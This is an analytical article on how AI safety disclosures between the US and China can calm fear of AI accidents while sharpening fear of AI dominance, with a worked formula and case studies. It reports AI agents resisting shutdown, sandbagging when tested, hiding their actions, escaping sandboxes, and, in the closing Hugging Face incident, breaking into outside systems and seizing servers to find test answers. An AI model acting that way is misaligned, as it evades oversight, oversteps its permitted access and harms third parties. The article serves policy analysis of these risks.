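# Assurances that ease fear of AI catastrophe but deepen fear of AI dominance

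## The two fears, and why calming one can raise the other

Governments and companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can work for long stretches without human direction. Some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government can fear such a project in another country for two reasons. *Fear of catastrophe* is a state's fear that the other state's AI will escape control or cause an accident that harms everyone. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent in a way they cannot stop or correct. *Fear of dominance* is a state's fear that the other state's AI will work as intended and give that state lasting power over it.

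An *assurance* is a statement, disclosure or act that one state uses to try to make another less afraid. The *discloser* is the state that gives the assurance, or a company based there. The *rival* is the state that judges it. The United States and China each take both roles. Officials in Beijing can read the safety tests that an American company publishes, and officials in Washington can read a list of AI risks published by a Chinese standards body.

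Evidence that a state controls its AI well eases fear of accidents but can deepen fear of dominance, because a system that reliably does what its operators want will also do so when they turn it against another country.

Many assurances about AI are documents that developers write for customers and for regulators at home. Four kinds are common:

- A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, test results and safeguards, usually when it releases the model.
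- A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do serious harm, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers report a score, or the hardest task the model completed.
- In an incident report, a developer or an outside body describes a failure or a misuse, how it came about and what has changed since.
- In a safety framework, a developer or a standards body sets out the risks it recognises and the safeguards it expects as systems grow more capable.

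A foreign official who reads one of these documents to learn how well a developer controls its system usually also learns how much the system can do.

### Both fears in one government

Chinese officials voiced both fears within two days in September 2026. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The next day the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a new edition of its AI risk framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework lists loss of control as a core risk, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

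The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the concern about control back two years through the earlier editions. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence as the trigger and a principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took that edition as a sign of growing concern among Chinese technical experts and policy advisers.

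The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), adds reports of what models have already done. The committee describes models that refused a shutdown command and disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some escaped an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement, and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee calls for research on common rules against catastrophic risk and for international consensus on keeping AI under human control.

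The same text also shows a fear of dominance. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 accuses certain countries of using technological monopoly and export controls to create barriers to development and deliberately cut off the global AI supply chain. Under network security, it warns that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capability in cyberspace. It also complains that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, whose internal files the developer keeps private. That complaint is directly relevant to American assurances because the leading American companies sell mostly closed models.

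The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. President Xi Jinping voiced the same concern at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he said AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. Public documents and speeches like these are still weak evidence of what drives decisions. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on whether states would sabotage each other's superintelligence projects, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will scale to superintelligence. People who doubt that they will have less reason to fear either AI catastrophe or AI dominance.

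American officials have their own version of the fear of dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that reports to Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of such a race, that the recommendation had not by then changed American policy much.

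### A simple model of a rival's fear

A short formula shows how an assurance can act on both fears at once. The formula and its numbers are this reference's own illustration and come from no published source. Let H stand for the harm that the rival expects from the discloser's project:

H = s[pL + (1 − p)D]

- s is the chance that the project reaches a critical capability, a level at which the system could either do catastrophic damage or overpower other states.
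- p is the chance that a system at that level then escapes control.
- L is the harm to the rival if the system escapes.
- D is the harm to the rival if the system stays under control and the discloser uses it to dominate.

The rival's fear of catastrophe is s × p × L, and its fear of dominance is s × (1 − p) × D. All four variables are the rival's own estimates.

Suppose the rival puts s at 0.4, p at 0.3, L at 100 and D at 60. Then H is 28.8, with 12 from catastrophe and 16.8 from dominance. If the discloser then publishes convincing evidence of control and the rival lowers p to 0.1, the catastrophe part falls to 4, the dominance part rises to 21.6, and H falls to 25.6. The table adds some variations.

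| Case | s | p | L | D | Catastrophe | Dominance | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assurance | 0.40 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| After it | 0.40 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 4.0 | 21.6 | 25.6 |
| After it, with more capability revealed | 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| After it, with much more revealed | 0.50 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Both harms equal, before | 0.40 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
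| Both harms equal, after | 0.40 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Dominance worse, before | 0.40 | 0.3 | 100 | 120 | 12.0 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| Dominance worse, after | 0.40 | 0.1 | 100 | 120 | 4.0 | 43.2 | 47.2 |

Evidence of better control lowers the rival's total fear only if L exceeds D. When p falls, the total falls by s × (L − D) times the drop. With D at 60, the total falls by 0.4 × 40 × 0.2, or 3.2. With D at 120, the same evidence raises it by 1.6, even though the rival has learned nothing new about how capable the project is. If the two harms are equal, the evidence doesn't change the total.

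Even where L is larger, an assurance can lose its benefit by revealing capability. A test report that persuades the rival that the system is safe may also persuade it that the project is further along than it thought. In the first example, the whole benefit disappears once s passes 0.45, and a government that had underrated a foreign project could easily revise its estimate by that much. D can also rise, for instance if the report shows that the system is good at breaking into foreign networks.

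The balance between the two fears matters as well as their total, because they tend to lead to different behaviour. In the first example, the assurance raises dominance's share of the rival's fear from 58 to 84 percent. Fear of catastrophe tends to prompt talks, since an accident would hurt the discloser too and both sides gain by preventing it. Fear of dominance tends to prompt racing or sabotage, since the discloser would gain what the rival lost. Promises do little to ease that fear. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say before it gained a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards. An assurance that slightly reduces a rival's total fear may therefore make the rival more inclined to race.

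Some published work supports the link between fear of catastrophe and willingness to negotiate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. It finds that this can happen when the cost of an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. By the paper's assessment, the scope for a moratorium looks limited at present, though there are signs that governments' estimates of the cost are rising. The Chinese framework offers a little more support, since its drafters call for international consensus when they discuss loss of control but make accusations when they discuss supply chains.

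The link is only a tendency, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state's survival is at risk whether another state loses control of a powerful AI or keeps it. In either case, they expect states to disable the threatening project, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats both a rival's strategic advantage and a rival's misaligned AI as motives for sabotage. Fear of catastrophe gives a government a reason to try talking first, but if talks fail and it believes a foreign project is about to lose control of its AI, it may well attack the project.

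### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out domestic politics because it treats each country as a single decision-maker with one estimate of each quantity. In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, as Delaney points out, so a company's assurance may not commit the government. Inside the rival state, a security ministry and an internet regulator may read the same system card and estimate p and D differently.

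The model also does not allow for several rivals. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. China could hope to catch up, which lowers its D. Evidence of control that reassures China might therefore alarm Russia.

Control also comes in degrees. In the incidents in the Chinese framework, models carried out their task but broke the rules along the way. These incidents fall between the only two cases the formula allows, a system that escapes and a system that obeys. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed test environment, at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. A state could use a system like that as a weapon and still have accidents with it, and its rival would then face both harms at once.

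The rival's response is also missing. If the rival reacts to an assurance by racing, the discloser may speed up too, and p may rise again. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition draws resources away from research on control, citing the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in support.

### How published accounts weigh the two dangers

Writers on a superintelligence race often start from the fear of dominance and then turn to loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) begins with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and with the arms race that can follow. It then adds loss of control as a third risk, which it describes as less familiar to policymakers.

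Katzke and Futerman link the dangers more closely. They grant the two main assumptions made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that, under those assumptions, the race endangers the state that runs it.

War is the earliest danger. A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, none of which supports racing. Its adversaries might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but that is very hard with a project of that size. Or its adversaries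 might think they could win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Preventing spying would not solve the problem either, because China can keep pace if it steals the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions for a decisive advantage make loss of control both more severe and more likely. A system that can overpower the armed forces of great powers would threaten the survival of the state that built it if it escaped. Only a very fast jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage, because other states could match or interrupt a slow one, and a fast jump leaves the least time to work out methods of control. In the formula, the conditions that make D large also make p and L large, so the quantities are less independent than the worked example suggests. Katzke and Futerman add a danger inside the winning country,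 where the few people who controlled the system could overpower everyone else, including democratic institutions.

In one of their examples, American leaders consider loss of control and Chinese military dominance equally bad. They believe they have a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they care only about survival, they will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. Proof that China's project was perfectly safe would not change their decision, because they consider safe Chinese dominance as bad as an accident. They would hold back only if the chance of China building a superintelligence at all fell below 10 percent.

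Not everyone ranks the harms that way. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who weighed the risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and judged slavery under the Nazis better than a chance of ending mankind. For a government that thinks like Compton, L is far larger than D, and evidence of control is very valuable.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They do not conclude that states must race. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so the two sides need only modest trust.

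That result depends on racing alone having a low payoff, which it has partly because the lone racer may lose control. An assurance that control is a solved problem removes some of that danger. If it raised the payoff from racing alone above 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's pursuit of its own interest leads both to the worse outcome. In the moratorium model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, lowering the expected harm from losing control likewise leaves less room for a moratorium. Convincing evidence of safety can therefore weaken the strongest reason for restraint that the two sides share.

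Delaney comes close to treating the two dangers as equally bad for China. An American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both countries, which would be "no better for China" than American dominance. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, using anything from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a one in four chance that this kind of deterrence will slow AI development. China might hold back because it fears escalation, expects to catch up, or sees no clear line that marks when to act.

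His advice on whether to calm China depends on the goal. People who want sabotage threats to slow the race should, he says, make China more worried about the dangers of racing, while those who want the United States to race ahead should invest in measures that persuade China it has nothing to fear from American dominance.

Much of this depends on how large D is, and specialists disagree. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The operation would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse, and the defender could use decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival can survive another state's lead, so D stays well below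 L and evidence of control reassures the rival. Katzke and Futerman start from the opposite premise, which they adopt from the advocates they criticise, and their equal ranking of the two harms follows from it.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, distinguishes what an AI system can do from what leaders think it can do. Fear that another state will soon be capable of a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible. On that view, Fearon's argument calms a rival only if the rival's leaders believe it. A published test result can also raise their estimate of D without changing the actual military balance.

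## How published test results reveal what a system can do

A developer that wants to show it is handling a dangerous model responsibly has to say how dangerous the model is. This usually happens in four steps:

1. The developer tests whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network.
2. It chooses safeguards to match the result, for example filters that block certain requests, or a rule that only approved customers may use the model.
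3. It publishes the result, because outsiders cannot judge the safeguards without knowing what they guard against.
4. A foreign government reads the result as a measure of what the model could do for the people who own it.

Good safeguards do little to calm a rival government, because they restrict customers but not the developer or any government the developer decides to help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and which the American company uses in some of its tests. An official in Beijing who learns that the customers' filters work well has learned nothing about what that version could do in American hands.

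A rival can also learn roughly the same thing, without the numbers, when a developer announces that a model is too dangerous to release. The rival can take the developer's best public model as a minimum and guess how much more capable the unreleased one is. The announcement is fairly easy to believe because the developer gives up sales by withholding the model.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos

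On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but still published more than 240 pages of test results and analysis. It had never before published a system card for a model without making that model generally available. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks, requires the company to explain how releasing a "significantly more capable" model changes its assessment of those risks, but the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic made that decision separately after seeing the test results, so a foreign reader could take it as a judgement about this particular model.

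*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. The model found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a working one by morning.

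Together the two documents give a foreign analyst a direct comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of programs, in tests on about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| Score for reproducing known flaws from a description (the CyberGym benchmark) | 0.67 | 0.83 |

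For a military planner, the costs and skill levels matter as much as the scores, because they suggest how many attacks a state could afford and how few experts it would need. The decision to restrict the model also pointed to the ability that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Readers who never opened the system card got the main point from headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

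Anthropic also published the system's limits. Outside testers found that an early version could attack small company networks with weak defences from start to finish. It completed one simulated attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulated network of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Limits like these might reassure a rival, but they can go out of date quickly. In May the British AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated networks, including one no model had solved before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

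More than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues described many of them only in general terms. For some they published a hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the document's contents, but it lets anyone check later that the document existed and has not changed. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The hashes make it harder for Anthropic to exaggerate its findings. A rival could also infer from them that an American company holds a stock of unrevealed flaws in software the rival may be using.

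Anthropic also had to explain why its models were suddenly improving faster. On its own index of overall ability, they were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period is taken to end. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the gains came from human researchers and not from AI speeding up its own development, which would have been alarming. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would give away research, though it showed more to outside reviewers. A Chinese reader who believes this has less reason to fear runaway progress, but also learns that Anthropic has made a research advance that Chinese companies may lack.

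The evidence on control was mixed. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But the company also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In terms of the earlier formula, a rival had strong grounds to raise s, its estimate that the project would reach a critical capability, but only modest grounds to lower p, its estimate that the system would escape.

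### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its announcement of the access programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. None of them is Chinese. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. By June it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which it did not list, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

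Anthropic also said in the April announcement that it was discussing Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. It gave those capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and it named China among the states behind past cyberattacks. A Chinese official could therefore learn from a single page what the model can do, that Anthropic was discussing it with the US government, and that Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead.

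In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, Ferren writes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Two weeks later the government let the company give Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

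### The reaction in Beijing

In early August 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were increasingly worried about Mythos and other advanced American models. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the officials saw the models as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary purposes. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) relays the report at length, and The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) also describes a concern about cyber capabilities.

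Bloomberg's sources said Beijing was not planning immediate action against Anthropic but was preparing possible responses, such as sanctioning American AI companies or putting them on a restricted-entity list, in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. Around the same time, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky each one is. At least one semi-official voice in China therefore favoured a restriction similar to the one Anthropic had used.

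Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his September warning in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that the warning named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. Chen called the models signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. In the translation that Martin quotes, he wrote that some countries and organisations can quickly find large numbers of flaws, connect attack paths automatically and complete complex hacks. His description is close to what Anthropic and its outside testers had published in April.

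### Did the disclosures cause the fear?

Chen's article is the best evidence that they did. He based his warning on what the models can do and did not allege that anyone had used either one against China. Bloomberg's sources also spoke of a potential weapon. Both accounts depend only on the published abilities.

But Anthropic's decision to publish may have mattered less than it seems, because the information was already getting out. Before the April announcement, a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Outsiders then confirmed much of the claim. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported an improvement over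 earlier models, clearest in attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* drew on about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. If Anthropic had stayed silent, Chinese officials would probably still have learned the main point, partly from test results that others published.

Bloomberg's sources directly raised a separate grievance about refused access, but that alone cannot explain the timing, because Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, before Mythos existed. The test results showed why being refused access now mattered more. A Chinese bank can use a domestic chatbot in place of an ordinary American one, but without Mythos it has no equally good way to find the flaws in its own systems that American companies can now find. The June order made things worse by showing that Washington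 could decide which foreigners used the model.

The causes are also hard to separate because the officials who spoke of a weapon knew about other events in the four months between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. These included the June order, an American threat of sanctions over alleged theft of AI technology, and accusations that Chinese developers had trained their models on Claude's output.

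There is no public evidence that the United States has used Mythos against China. According to InternetUA, the US government had barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military uses. The ban makes it less likely that Mythos was already an American weapon, although the government could lift it. Secret intelligence is harder to rule out, because Chen runs the ministry that would hold it and would have good reason to leave it out of a public article. Ferren adds that unauthorised parties had reportedly gained access to restricted models, so published documents were not the only possible source.

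Some of the distrust has little to do with test results. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies because they can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China and has called its ruling party the most powerful threat among authoritarian governments. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who fears a future in which Anthropic controls the most advanced AI forever. Liu objects to the concentration of power, and presumably would do so regardless of how Mythos scored on Firefox.

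The most likely explanation combines these causes. Chinese officials saw from the test results what the models could do, and from the access rules and Anthropic's politics who would benefit. A better test would be China's reaction to an American model that had equally alarming published scores but that Chinese organisations were free to use. If officials accepted that model calmly, the denial of access would look like the larger cause.

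### The statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a potentially more important finding in much less detail. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Both promptly told the US government, then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

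The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards. Each choice about what to include tells a foreign government something:

| What the companies did | What a foreign government can infer |
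|---|---|
| Disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics | A software patch will not be enough, and any system that relies on the same mathematics may be exposed, including its own |
| Disclosed that the post-quantum standards are unaffected | The weaknesses are probably in the older methods that those standards replace |
| Moved their own switch to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027 | Both companies take the danger seriously enough to pay for haste |
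| Left out the names of the affected algorithms | It cannot tell which of its systems to fix first |
| Withheld their methods | It cannot repeat the attacks or judge how much computing power they need |
| Withheld the exact dates of discovery | It cannot tell how long the US government has known |

The early report to Washington is likely to worry a rival most. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects sensitive American networks and also spies on foreign communications. A rival does not know whether the NSA received enough detail to build an attack, or whether it has tried. The promise that the public faces no immediate threat does not rule out either possibility, because an intelligence agency may have the resources for an attack that criminals do not.

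The statement is more reassuring to governments that fear an accident, such as a leak or a careless release. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. But governments that fear American power learn from the same statement that two unreleased models can find new weaknesses in widely used codes, and that the results are closely guarded in the United States.

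The companies left out so much that readers had to guess, and they guessed cautiously. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that any system based on RSA or elliptic curves, two families of codes used across the internet, might be affected. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported his advice the next day in *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026). It also reported the NSA's assessment that the AI findings, on top of the existing risk from quantum computers, were a major threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Chinese readers therefore knew that an American spy agency considered the discovery serious, but they had no way to measure it. It is too soon to know how Chinese officials will respond to the statement.

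### MiniMax's findings

Zhidongxi presented the American discoveries alongside cryptographic findings from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax did announce such findings, but it did so two weeks before the American statement, and the targets were different. Its post of 20 November, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, describes attacks on designs from past US standards competitions, schemes from recent research papers and public challenge problems.

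An unreleased model broke the hash function Waterfall-256 by finding different inputs with the same hash in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. It also cut the size of a key calculation for the encryption scheme LOCKER from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) describes the schemes as experimental. Neither became a standard, so few people, if any, depend on them.

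The choice of targets explains much of the difference in openness. MiniMax attacked abandoned designs, so it could publish its papers and code at little risk, and anyone can run the code to check its claims. The American companies could not do the same for codes in daily use without helping attackers. MiniMax's openness also lets American officials measure how well a Chinese model breaks codes, which is the kind of information Beijing got from the Mythos documents. The results may reassure Chinese officials somewhat too, though success against abandoned designs is weak evidence that China could match the December findings.

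### Early warning as a reply

Anthropic and OpenAI defend this kind of testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In June Anthropic made a related argument about Mythos, saying it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, withholding the findings would have gained little time and left everyone less prepared.

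Rivals can use the warning too. The makers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in April, and a Chinese power company can install those fixes as easily as an American one. The post-quantum standards are public, so China can adopt them if it trusts an American agency's choice.

In the formula, a warning that leads to better defences lowers D, the harm a rival expects from American dominance. In the earlier example where s rose to 0.45, the assurance revealed a capability that cancelled its whole benefit and left the rival's total fear at 28.8. If the rival can also use the warning to protect its networks, and D falls from 60 to 50, the total drops to about 24.8. A disclosure that reveals a dangerous ability can therefore still leave a rival less afraid if it also helps the rival defend itself.

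The help is uneven, though. By June the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. Until a fix is ready, people with access to Mythos know about a flaw that others do not. Software that only Chinese organisations use may never be scanned. The cryptography warning is even less specific, and new standards cannot protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded.

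Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the US Department of Defense, wants as many defenders as possible to have advanced AI tools, even if some attackers get them too. He notes that people who run open-source projects and bug-bounty programmes have long accepted that risk. But he also supports keeping advanced cyber capabilities from China. He cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones, and he urges the United States to use that time to strengthen its own networks and those of its allies. A Chinese official could see those months as a period in which American defences improve faster than China's, while American models can already find the flaws in both.

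## How incident reports reveal both weakness and strength

A developer that publishes an incident report admits that its controls failed. A foreign government may then conclude that the project is closer to an accident than it had thought, though it may also give the developer some credit for candour. But the developer can rarely explain the failure without describing what the system managed to do. That description can be stronger evidence of capability than a test score, because the system acted against a real target.

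The balance between the two fears shifts as the discloser repairs its controls. In the earlier example, the rival put the harm from an escaped system (L) at 100 and the harm from dominance (D) at 60. Suppose a serious incident raises the rival's estimates of both the chance that the project will reach a critical capability (s) and the chance that the system will then escape (p), and the discloser later convinces the rival that the repairs work.

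| Stage | s | p | Catastrophe | Dominance | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.40 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| After the first report | 0.45 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 34.2 |
| After convincing repairs | 0.45 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

At first, the rival's fear of dominance falls slightly even though the system looks stronger, because a state cannot rely on a weapon it does not control. The repairs then reduce the rival's fear of catastrophe, but the rival still remembers what the system did, so its fear of dominance ends higher than it began.

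### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a large set of tasks built from real software flaws, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the test used about 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own. They ran in a sandbox that let them install software through an internal server but was supposed to keep them off the internet.

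OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, and news reports give the sequence:

- On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the internal server to reach the internet.
- They guessed that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its live systems, using passwords and keys that people had left exposed online as well as flaws in the company's software. They copied four private collections of code.
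- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. The next day it made the connection and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

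Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they did it to solve the test.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In its first notice, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI was open about its models' capabilities. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". It said it was publishing early partly to help people judge what models can now do, and that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

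The notice left out the unreleased model's name, how OpenAI had trained it and how far it surpassed Sol. A week later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted it. Readers who feared another escape could take some comfort from that, but those who feared American power learned that OpenAI can build a model that is better at hacking than the one it sells, and that it has stored the model without saying that it destroyed it.

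OpenAI was slower to reveal its own mistakes. Its first notice called the test environment "highly isolated" and said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't say when. The August report showed that the team discovered it three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

The report also listed warnings that OpenAI had missed. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on the internal server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI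 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

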